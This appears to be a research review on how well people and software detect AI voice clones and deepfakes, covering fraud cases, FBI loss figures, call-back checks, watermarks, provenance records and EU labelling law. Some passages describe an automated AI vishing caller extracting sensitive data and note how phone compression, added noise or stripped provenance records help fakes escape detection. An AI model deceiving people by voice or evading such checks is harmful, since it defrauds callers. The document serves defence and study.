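Training helps only people who think to use it, and someone who answers the phone usually has no reason to suspect an AI-generated voice. In a detection experiment, participants know that some of the voices are fake, hear them clearly and have nothing else to do. A fraud victim has to decide whether the caller is who they claim to be while dealing with an emergency the fraudster has invented. Most of these differences favour the fraudster, but a live call lets the victim ask questions, hang up and check the story with someone else.

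### Listeners who aren't expecting a fake

In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) tested 31 people in the Czech Republic who thought they were trying out voice messaging. Each person got five WhatsApp voice messages in the same narrator's voice. Every message contained three statements about a country, one of them false, and the participant had to reply with the false one. In one message, software had converted another speaker's voice into the narrator's. The researchers had asked participants to report anything unusual.

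Nobody reported the fake message during the game. Afterwards, 13 people said a recording had poor sound quality, but only one described a sign of synthetic speech. When the researchers revealed that at least one message was fake, 26 of the 31 picked the right one and no others. The flaws were therefore audible, but most people had either ignored them or blamed a bad recording. About a third said they hadn't considered that a recording might be fake, because they were concentrating on the facts.

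The participants were acquaintances of the researchers, with an average age of 22, and four in ten worked in IT, so they should have been more alert to deepfakes than most people. Twelve specialists rated the fake's quality at only 3 out of 5 on average, and a better clone would presumably arouse even less suspicion. Groh and colleagues similarly found that unwarned listeners to political speeches were hardly more suspicious of synthetic voices than of genuine ones.

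Distraction alone may matter less than the lack of a warning. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, 30 people judged whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned while doing a light memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and they did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. Unlike the WhatsApp players, these listeners knew they were listening for fakes. A simple memory task is far less demanding than a call from a child who seems to be in trouble, so the experiment can't show how people perform when they are frightened.

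A study cited in the same paper suggests that a familiar voice can make people less likely to suspect a clone. Participants recognised a clone of a familiar professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time, though without a false alarm rate, that figure doesn't show how well they distinguished the clone from the professor.

### What a phone line does to a voice

Researchers have rarely tested people on telephone audio. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* reviews 12 studies of cloned or synthetic voices. Eight ran online, two over web-conferencing software and two in a laboratory. Only one of the conferencing studies sent the voices through the call, while participants in the other played the clips on their own computers. Both conferencing studies tested blind or partially sighted people, and accuracy in each was between about 50% and 60%. The two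 studies are too loosely matched to show whether compression affects accuracy.

A traditional telephone line carries almost nothing above about 3,400 hertz, so it loses much of the sound of breathing and of consonants such as "s" and "f". This loss can hide a generator's flaws, and it also removes details that make a genuine caller sound human. Both effects should make real and cloned voices harder to tell apart. People also expect a bad line, so they can blame it for anything odd they hear.

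Playback equipment seems to matter. In a second experiment by Malinka and colleagues, 85 people heard a real and a fake recording of the same words and picked the fake. Headphone users were right 91.5% of the time and loudspeaker users 81.4%, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both scores are high because participants could compare two versions of the same sentence.

In April 2026, Patti Adank and Han Wang published an experiment showing that voice clones are easier to understand in background noise than the people they copy. *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments than real humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers used ElevenLabs to clone ten speakers from different parts of England, with nearly six minutes of speech from each. Eighty British listeners then heard sentences mixed with a steady hiss at four levels, from quieter than the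 voice to louder, and typed the words they heard. They got 67.5% of the words right with the clones and 54.1% with the human speakers.

The clones' pitch and loudness fluctuated less from moment to moment than those of natural voices, which may make the clones easier to separate from the hiss. AIP Publishing's press release, *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), states that the advantage also appeared with elderly listeners, with Americans, and with sound filtered to imitate a cochlear implant. It quotes Adank as saying that clones were "up to 20% more intelligible", a figure that also appears in the preprint, *Cloned voices are easier to understand in noise than their human originals*. But the abstract of the published paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*, gives 13.4%, which is the difference in percentage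 points between the two scores.

A fraudster could therefore add street noise to a call, and the victim would still understand the instructions. The noise might also hide the clone's flaws, but the experiment measured only how many words people understood in noise, not how well they detected clones. In a separate test, listeners heard the same sentence from a person and from that person's clone, and picked the human 70.4% of the time. The formula for paired tasks converts this to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.76, almost the same as the 0.73 in the study of other ElevenLabs clones by Barrington and colleagues. The clones in this test were therefore no harder to detect, even though they were easier to understand than the human speakers.

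### When the caller can answer back

Some fraudulent calls only play a recording, and in others the caller holds a conversation. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions, since their listeners judged long, unscripted clips more accurately. They also advise ignoring background noise, which varies too much between genuine calls to be a useful cue.

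A longer conversation could also make the deception more convincing. In the same researchers' identity study, people who heard longer clips were more likely to say that two recordings were of the same speaker. The analysis pooled pairs of real recordings with pairs that included a clone, so it doesn't show that longer clones are more convincing. Still, a victim who listens for longer may get better at noticing synthetic speech but also become more certain that the voice is their son's. A fraudster who uses live voice conversion can improvise, because a person is doing the talking, so asking questions is more useful for checking what the caller knows than for judging the voice.

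*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested live conversations with an AI caller. Vishing is voice phishing, which uses phone calls to obtain money or confidential information. After the call, the researchers told participants they had been talking to an AI and asked when they first suspected it. Only 3.75% said they never had, 6.25% said towards the end, and about 8% said midway, so most apparently suspected it before the midpoint. However, people who have just learned the answer may exaggerate how soon they guessed it. The system also used 2024 technology.

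*Can You Tell It's AI?* reports that the AI caller still obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. It also cites research showing that people often comply with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. Noticing that a caller is a machine doesn't tell people whether the call is fraudulent, since many legitimate companies use automated voices.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested 22 listeners on four scripts modelled on common banking, tax, lottery and prize scams. Each script covered only the first 10 to 15 seconds of a call, and the listeners heard it read by both a person and a generic AI voice. They were right only 37.5% of the time. The paper describes this as a d′ near zero, but with equal numbers of real and fake clips, a score that far below 50% requires a negative d′, about −0.6 for unbiased listeners. The listeners seem to have noticed a difference but misinterpreted it. The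 human speakers were two recruits reading a script that included every "uh" and "um", so they may have sounded less natural than real fraudsters. With only two human and two AI voices, the study is weak evidence about scam calls in general.

### Documented cases

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call that used an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician was paid $150 to make the 40-second recording with ElevenLabs. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that transmitted them was fined $1 million. Voters knew Biden's voice well, but they couldn't question a recording.

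The best-known fraud by video call, which came to light in 2024, cost a multinational company in Hong Kong about $25 million. In Malinka and colleagues' summary, a finance worker became suspicious after receiving a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The worker then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The call removed these doubts, and the worker transferred the money.

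People usually detect fakes better when they have both picture and sound, but the worker was more suspicious of a written message than of the video call. The message contained an unusual request, which the call seemed to confirm. Seeing several familiar colleagues on screen probably made the request more believable, but they all came from the same fraudster and so provided no independent confirmation.

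An odd voice sometimes exposes a fraud. In 2021, people posing as YouTube executives arranged a call with Goldman Sachs about a $40 million investment, and the bank's team became suspicious because the voice sounded digitally altered. Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts, and victims who never discover that a voice was fake can't report it.

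The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists more recent warnings about impersonation. Alerts in May and December 2025 concerned people who sent messages while posing as senior US officials. Another December alert concerned criminals who used altered pictures or video as "proof of life" in fake kidnappings. The report also describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips, coughs or sneezes didn't match the sound, the same kind of mismatch that helped viewers identify lip-synced videos. The reported losses from these interviews were small because the impostors mostly wanted access to company networks.

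### How much money is involved

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints labeled "AI Related", with losses of $893.3 million. The label means only that a complaint mentions AI, so the total could include losses from chatbot-written messages and perhaps even from a worthless investment in an AI company. It therefore doesn't measure losses from cloned voices or fake video alone.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
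|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. In these schemes, fraudsters may use AI to write thousands of personalised messages or to produce fake celebrity endorsements. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Hong Kong case, and "distress" scams, in which the caller poses as a loved one in trouble, make up a much smaller share. Business email compromise covers fraudulent payment requests made through hacked email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meetings. The FBI puts losses from distress scams at just over $5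 million. It describes voice cloning as one of the methods but doesn't state how much of that sum involved it.

The true losses from AI-assisted impersonation could be much higher, since a victim who believed a cloned voice may never mention AI. The FBI argues that the gap between total investment losses and AI-related ones shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would also exist if most investment fraud didn't use AI. Earlier figures aren't available for comparison, because 2025 was the first year with a label for AI-related losses.

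People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the total, a figure that AARP, the American organisation for older people, also reports. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but had 39% of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint. Some studies found that older listeners are worse at detecting fake voices, but we can't tell from these figures whether that contributed to the losses, because investment fraud depends mostly on other methods and older people often have more savings to lose.

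### How often a suspicion would be right

If cloned voices are rare, even an attentive listener will raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls use a clone, and that the listener matches the group in the study by Barrington and colleagues, with a hit rate of 60.8% and a false alarm rate of 32.6%. The listener would flag about 6 of the 10 cloned calls and about 3,257 of the 9,990 real ones.

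| | Calls | Called fake | Accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Genuine caller | 9,990 | 3,257 | 6,733 |

If 10 of 10,000 calls use a cloned voice, the listener flags about 3,263 calls, and about 6 of those are clones. The chance that a call is fake is therefore about 1 in 540 if the listener flags it and about 1 in 1,700 if the listener accepts it, compared with 1 in 1,000 before listening. For half the flagged calls to be fake at the same hit rate, the listener could wrongly flag only about 6 of the 9,990 genuine calls. That would require a d′ of about 3.5, compared with 0.73 for these listeners.

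The figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Someone who answered calls normally, without trying to detect fakes, would raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer clones. The chance of fraud also depends on what the caller wants. If one in ten calls from a relative who urgently needs money were fraudulent, the chance of fraud would be about 17% when the listener judged the voice fake and about 6% when the listener judged it real. A 6% chance of losing the money is still too high for most people to make a transfer without checking. At these levels of accuracy, people can learn more about the risk from the request than from the sound of the voice.

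### Checks that don't depend on the voice

Many organisations still treat a recognised voice as authorisation. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the examples of a bank that approves transfers over the phone and an employee who follows instructions because the caller sounds like the boss. Three common precautions instead require evidence that a fraudster can't produce by copying a voice.

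In a call-back, the person who receives the request hangs up and dials a number they already have, such as one from their contacts, a staff directory or the back of a bank card. They should not use a number the caller gives them or trust the number on the screen, which fraudsters can fake. A call-back works because the fraudster controls the incoming call but normally not the real person's phone. It fails if the fraudster has taken over that person's number through SIM swapping, which was the subject of 971 complaints to the FBI in 2025. A more common problem may be that nobody answers, or that the fraudster has already given an excuse for why the usual number won't work.

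A code word is more useful when a relative might be calling from an unfamiliar number. The family agrees on the word in person beforehand, and whoever receives the call asks for it. A pet's name or a birthday would be a poor choice, since a fraudster may find it on social media. People can forget the word in an emergency, so a wrong answer should lead to another check rather than be treated as proof that the caller is an impostor.

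Requiring a second approval stops one employee from making a large company payment alone, but the second person has to confirm the request separately. In the Hong Kong case, a second approver on the same video call would have seen the same fake colleagues and might also have been convinced. A call-back to the real chief financial officer would probably have exposed the fraud.

Such checks work best when the type of request triggers them, whether or not anyone is suspicious. In the experiment by Malinka and colleagues, none of the WhatsApp players reported the fake message, although they had been told to report anything unusual. A company that asks staff to verify only suspicious calls could expect similar results.

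Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 calls in the example ask for money, a password or a change of bank details, including all 10 that use a clone. Calling back every time would catch all 10 clones, as long as the fraudsters didn't control the real numbers, and 90 of the call-backs would be unnecessary. If people skipped a third of the call-backs, they would catch about 7 clones, one more than by listening. They would make about 60 unnecessary call-backs, compared with 3,257 false alarms from listening. Listening experiments don't measure how often people skip call-backs, but a claim of urgency or secrecy, as in the Hong Kong case, gives people a reason to skip them.

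The FBI describes a case in which confirming payment instructions prevented a loss, although the fraud used email instead of a cloned voice. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of an earlier complaint, and it asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

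The FBI's general advice, reprinted in the Banner Press, is to "Take a Beat" by resisting pressure to act quickly and assessing the situation before handing over money or personal information. A pause gives the victim time to make the call-back. Anyone who has already paid should immediately ask their bank to recall the transfer, then file a complaint with the FBI. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Most victims can't count on recovering that much, because those cases are a small fraction of all complaints and the team can freeze only money it reaches before the criminals move it.

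## Do watermarks, provenance records and automatic detectors protect sound as well as pictures?

Calling back protects someone who gets a call from a supposed relative, but it doesn't help with a picture or recording found online. Provenance records, watermarks and automatic detectors can help there. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how it was made and edited. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself that software can read. An automatic detector looks for traces of AI generation in files that may have neither.

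Watermarks, provenance records and automatic detectors all exist for sound as well as pictures, and European law now requires marks on both. They help least with phone calls, because a call transmits no file that could carry a provenance record, and a fraudster can choose a voice generator that adds no watermark.

### How a provenance record is made and checked

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes a record that a camera, editing program or AI generator creates in four steps:

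1. It collects statements about the file, called assertions, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It combines references to the assertions and the hash into a claim, and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a unit called a manifest, usually stored inside the file.

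An editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. C2PA recommends doing this only at significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, because signing requires computation and sometimes an online connection.

Software checks a file in the order that C2PA sets out. It finds the newest manifest and its claim, verifies the signature and time stamp, and checks whether the signer's credentials have been revoked. It then checks the assertions and the records of any older files used as ingredients. Finally, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

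A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements in it about that exact file. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, so the record is only as trustworthy as the signer. An accurate record can also accompany a fake. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to a recorder that signs its files, the record will correctly describe a real recording of a synthetic voice.

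A missing provenance record is not evidence that a file is fake. Many devices never create these records, and *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google's watermark, notes that they are often stripped by accident and are trivial to remove.

### How a watermark is embedded and read

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains the version for pictures, in which a program called an encoder slightly changes a finished image and a matching decoder later looks for those changes. Because the encoder works on the finished image, it can mark the output of any generator.

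AudioSeal, from researchers at Meta, does the same for speech. One network adds a faint signal to a recording and another detects it. The researchers trained the two networks together, penalising changes that people would hear. The penalty accounts for auditory masking, the ear's tendency to miss a quiet sound near a louder one in time and pitch.

The detector for AudioSeal watermarks gives a result for every moment of a recording instead of one for the whole file, so it can find a few synthetic words in otherwise genuine speech. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) reports near-perfect detection after a wide range of edits. The watermark can also carry a message that identifies the model or version. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the detector is up to a hundred times faster than earlier ones.

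A watermark detector needs a threshold for how closely a file must match the watermark. If, for example, a watermark were a pattern of 32 bits and unmarked files produced random bits, all 32 would match by chance in about one file in 4.3 billion. Compression can corrupt a few bits of a real watermark, so the detector might allow up to four errors. Chance matches would then occur in about one file in 100,000. This is far below the false alarm rate of human listeners, but a service that checks billions of files would still produce tens of thousands of false matches.

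If a detector finds a watermark, a tool that adds that watermark almost certainly generated or altered at least part of the file. The content isn't necessarily misleading, since an advertiser, for example, may have used the tool openly. If the detector finds nothing, the file may be genuine, it may come from a generator with a different watermark or none, or editing may have destroyed the watermark.

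### Which media have them, and what survives

Provenance records are easiest to add to photographs, because the camera can sign the file when it takes the picture. Leica's M11-P camera and Google's Pixel 10 phone both do this. According to the technical website imgkey, WAV, a common audio format, can also hold these records, as can JPEG and MP4.

Watermarks already cover a great deal of sound. Google's SynthID has watermarked 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Google figures reported in Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI* (2026). That audio would amount to about 32 billion clips if they averaged a minute each. Anyone can now upload an image, video or audio file to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page to check it for the watermark.

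Coverage is less even outside Google. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reports that OpenAI applied the watermark only to images when it adopted SynthID in May 2026. ElevenLabs matters more for sound because its voice clones appear in most of the recent listening experiments. It has announced that it will join, and Massin (2026) names it as a partner in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. But the detector page doesn't mention ElevenLabs among its examples of partners whose files it can check, which are OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. A clean result for a voice recording therefore doesn't rule out ElevenLabs as the source.

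Records and watermarks also differ in how well they survive copying. The table shows what to expect from the way each works.

| What happens to the file | Provenance record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or screen recording | Lost, because the copy is a new file | Can survive, because the copy reproduces the marked picture |
| Re-encoding, for example by a social media platform | Often lost, and otherwise no longer matches the content | Designed to survive ordinary compression |
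| Phone call | Never sent | Survives only if enough of the signal lies in the range of pitches the line carries |
| Playback through a loudspeaker into a microphone | Lost | Weakened by echo, noise and the equipment |

Screenshots are the most common way to copy a picture without its file, and they leave the picture nearly intact. The equivalent ways of copying sound change it more, because a phone line cuts off the higher frequencies and a loudspeaker adds the acoustics of the room. An audio watermark that survives compression may therefore still fail on a call, and tests on edited files can't show whether it does.

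A surviving watermark can sometimes help restore a lost provenance record. heise online explains that a watermark may contain a unique identifier that software can use to look up the original data. This works only if someone has stored that data.

### Detectors on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Automatic detectors work without the cooperation of whoever made the fake. They learn from examples of real and synthetic media, so their accuracy depends on how closely a new fake resembles those examples. The accuracy of the speech detectors that Mai and colleagues tested ranged from perfect on familiar fakes to worse than guessing on unfamiliar ones.

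*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets developers had originally used to test them. A 50% drop would reduce even a perfect AUC of 1 to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The table shows the AUC of one open-source detector for each medium, first as released and then after further training on part of the new collection. The last column gives the best commercial detector.

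| Medium | Open-source detector | As released | After further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | AASIST | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Images | UFD | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Audio had the worst score before further training and the best afterwards. As released, AASIST detected 51% of the fake recordings but also flagged 63% of the real ones as fake. After training on similar material, it detected 76% of the fakes and flagged only 12% of the real recordings. The recordings evidently contained plenty of signs that could separate real from fake, but the released version relied on the wrong ones.

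The image detector, UFD, labeled virtually all the generated images as fake, but also 99% of the real ones. It was right 63% of the time only because about 63% of the images were fake, so accuracy alone can mislead. Further training of UFD didn't help.

On the material tested, good commercial audio detectors did as well as good image detectors, and detectors did worst on video. These results don't show that software detects fake sound more easily than fake pictures, because the researchers collected whatever was circulating in each medium and didn't try to match the recordings, images and videos for difficulty.

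These fakes are now two years old. The detector in the 2026 listening game by Müller and Choong did far better than the players, so newer detectors can evidently handle a wide range of voices. But a score on a fixed collection doesn't show how well they would detect fakes from generators released later. Garina (2026) reports in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the EU's expert-drafted code of practice on marking AI content treats detection without marks as not yet reliable enough, and that there are no widely accepted benchmarks for judging it.

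### Detection during a live call

A detector on a live call has to produce a result while the caller is still talking. AudioSeal is fast enough to check streaming audio for a watermark, which would expose callers who use a tool whose watermark the phone can read. For all other clones, the detector has to look for flaws in speech that the phone line has compressed.

False alarms are the main obstacle. The published figures for the best commercial audio detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* imply that it caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% or 7% of the real recordings. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls with 10 clones, it would catch about 8 clones and flag between 600 and 700 genuine callers. That is better than the listener, who caught 6 clones and flagged more than 3,200 genuine callers. But if a phone wrongly flagged about one genuine caller in fifteen, its owner would soon learn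 to ignore the warnings.

The manufacturer could set a stricter threshold that allows, say, one false alarm per 1,000 genuine calls. If suspicion scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 (a d′ of about 2.1) would then catch only about 16% of clones. In 10,000 calls, the owner would get 10 false alarms, and 8 or 9 of the 10 clones would pass without a warning.

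Checking a call while it is happening makes false alarms more likely. A detector that checks the audio every four seconds runs 75 checks in a five-minute call. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 7% of genuine calls will set off at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because an odd voice or bad line affects the whole call, so errors tend to cluster in the same calls. Waiting for more speech before deciding reduces false alarms, but by then the victim may already believe the caller's story.

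Live detection also reduces privacy, because the software must process private conversations, nearly all of them genuine. If it runs on a company's server, that company receives the call. Running it on the phone avoids this but limits the size of the detector. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) similarly say that software that reads marks in files should ideally run on the user's own device.

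Even a perfect detector would answer only whether the voice is synthetic, not whether the caller is who they claim to be.

### What the law requires for sound

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the marks. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

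Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose this to the audience, and they got no extra time to comply. The hidden mark isn't enough, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool. The duty doesn't cover private, non-professional use.

The law formally treats sound and pictures alike. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, define audio as any audible signal, including music. If a video has a soundtrack, the provider must mark both the picture and the sound, so the rule also covers clips that pair real footage with a cloned voice. Realistic speech in a particular person's voice needs a mark, and the guidelines' examples of deepfakes include a podcast that clones its own presenters' voices. An audiobook that uses a cloned voice for a fictional character is not a deepfake, as long as nobody is deceived about who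 is narrating.

Two exemptions matter more for voices than for photographs. Synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate don't need a mark. Providers may also leave output unmarked if people consume it immediately and nobody records it, but only where marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows the content is synthetic. The guidelines give video games and virtual reality as examples. This exemption wouldn't excuse a fraudster who converts their voice during a call, because they don't tell the victim the voice is synthetic.

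Article 50 also requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This applies to automated telephone systems. The rule should make legitimate AI callers easier to recognise, though criminals can ignore it.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out detailed steps that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code normally requires at least two layers of marking, because no single technique is good enough. For sound and pictures, this means in practice signed data in the file plus a watermark. Providers must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, a person with a suspicious recording may have to try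 several companies' detectors.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The 103 that signed the section for providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai and Synthesia, which makes videos of talking avatars. ElevenLabs is not on the list. It must still obey the law, but it will have to show its compliance in some other way.

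Social media platforms that only pass on other people's content have no marking or labelling duties under the AI Act. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but even if a company complies fully, its marks can be lost when users share the file.

Rules outside the EU also cover sound. China has required both perceptible labels and hidden data on AI-generated content since September 2025, and for audio the label can be a spoken notice or a signal tone. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies to images, video and audio but not text, and it will extend to large platforms in 2027. In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's prior consent. This rule doesn't rely on labels, which phone calls don't carry.

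### Do labels and detector verdicts help people?

A label helps only people who notice it, and it is harder to get a label noticed in sound than in a picture. An icon can stay on a picture while someone looks at it. The European code requires a spoken disclaimer for recordings without a picture, and eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that longer recordings must repeat it. Someone who listens only between two disclaimers will hear neither, and a short extract may contain none.

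The EU tested its icons on people in several member states before publishing them. People noticed and understood an icon better when it came with a word such as "modified", as Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) also reports. This is useful evidence for pictures and video, but it doesn't show how many listeners take in a spoken disclaimer. People who notice a label may also draw the wrong conclusion from it, because it only discloses how someone made the content. A labelled video may be accurate, and an unlabelled photograph may have a false caption.

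Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If people get used to labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a recording is real, even though people who intend to deceive are the least likely to add one.

A detector helps in a different way, because its verdict has a chance of error that the user has to weigh. The table uses signal detection theory to roughly estimate how well people and the best commercial detectors from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* would perform together. It assumes that people's sensitivity (d′) is 0.73 for voices, 0.4 for images and 0.8 for video, which are typical values in the recent experiments. It also assumes that half the items are fake, that people and software make independent errors, and that neither favours "real" or "fake".

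| Medium | People alone | Detector alone | Best possible combination | Equal weight to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 64% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Images | 58% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Video | 66% | 72% | 76% | 75% |

On these figures, everyone would do much better with a good detector than without one. For voices and images, though, people's own judgement would add almost nothing to the detector's result, and those who gave the two equal weight would do slightly worse than if they had accepted the result. Their judgement would help much only with video, because the detector is weaker there and people are a little better. The people and the detectors were tested on different fakes, so the table is only a rough guide to the pattern.

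A bad detector would do harm. AASIST as released rated real recordings as slightly more suspicious than fake ones, so a listener who trusted it would do worse than one who ignored it. UFD would have labelled nearly every real photograph as fake. Users can't tell from a confident verdict whether the detector is reliable or has encountered the generator behind the clip.
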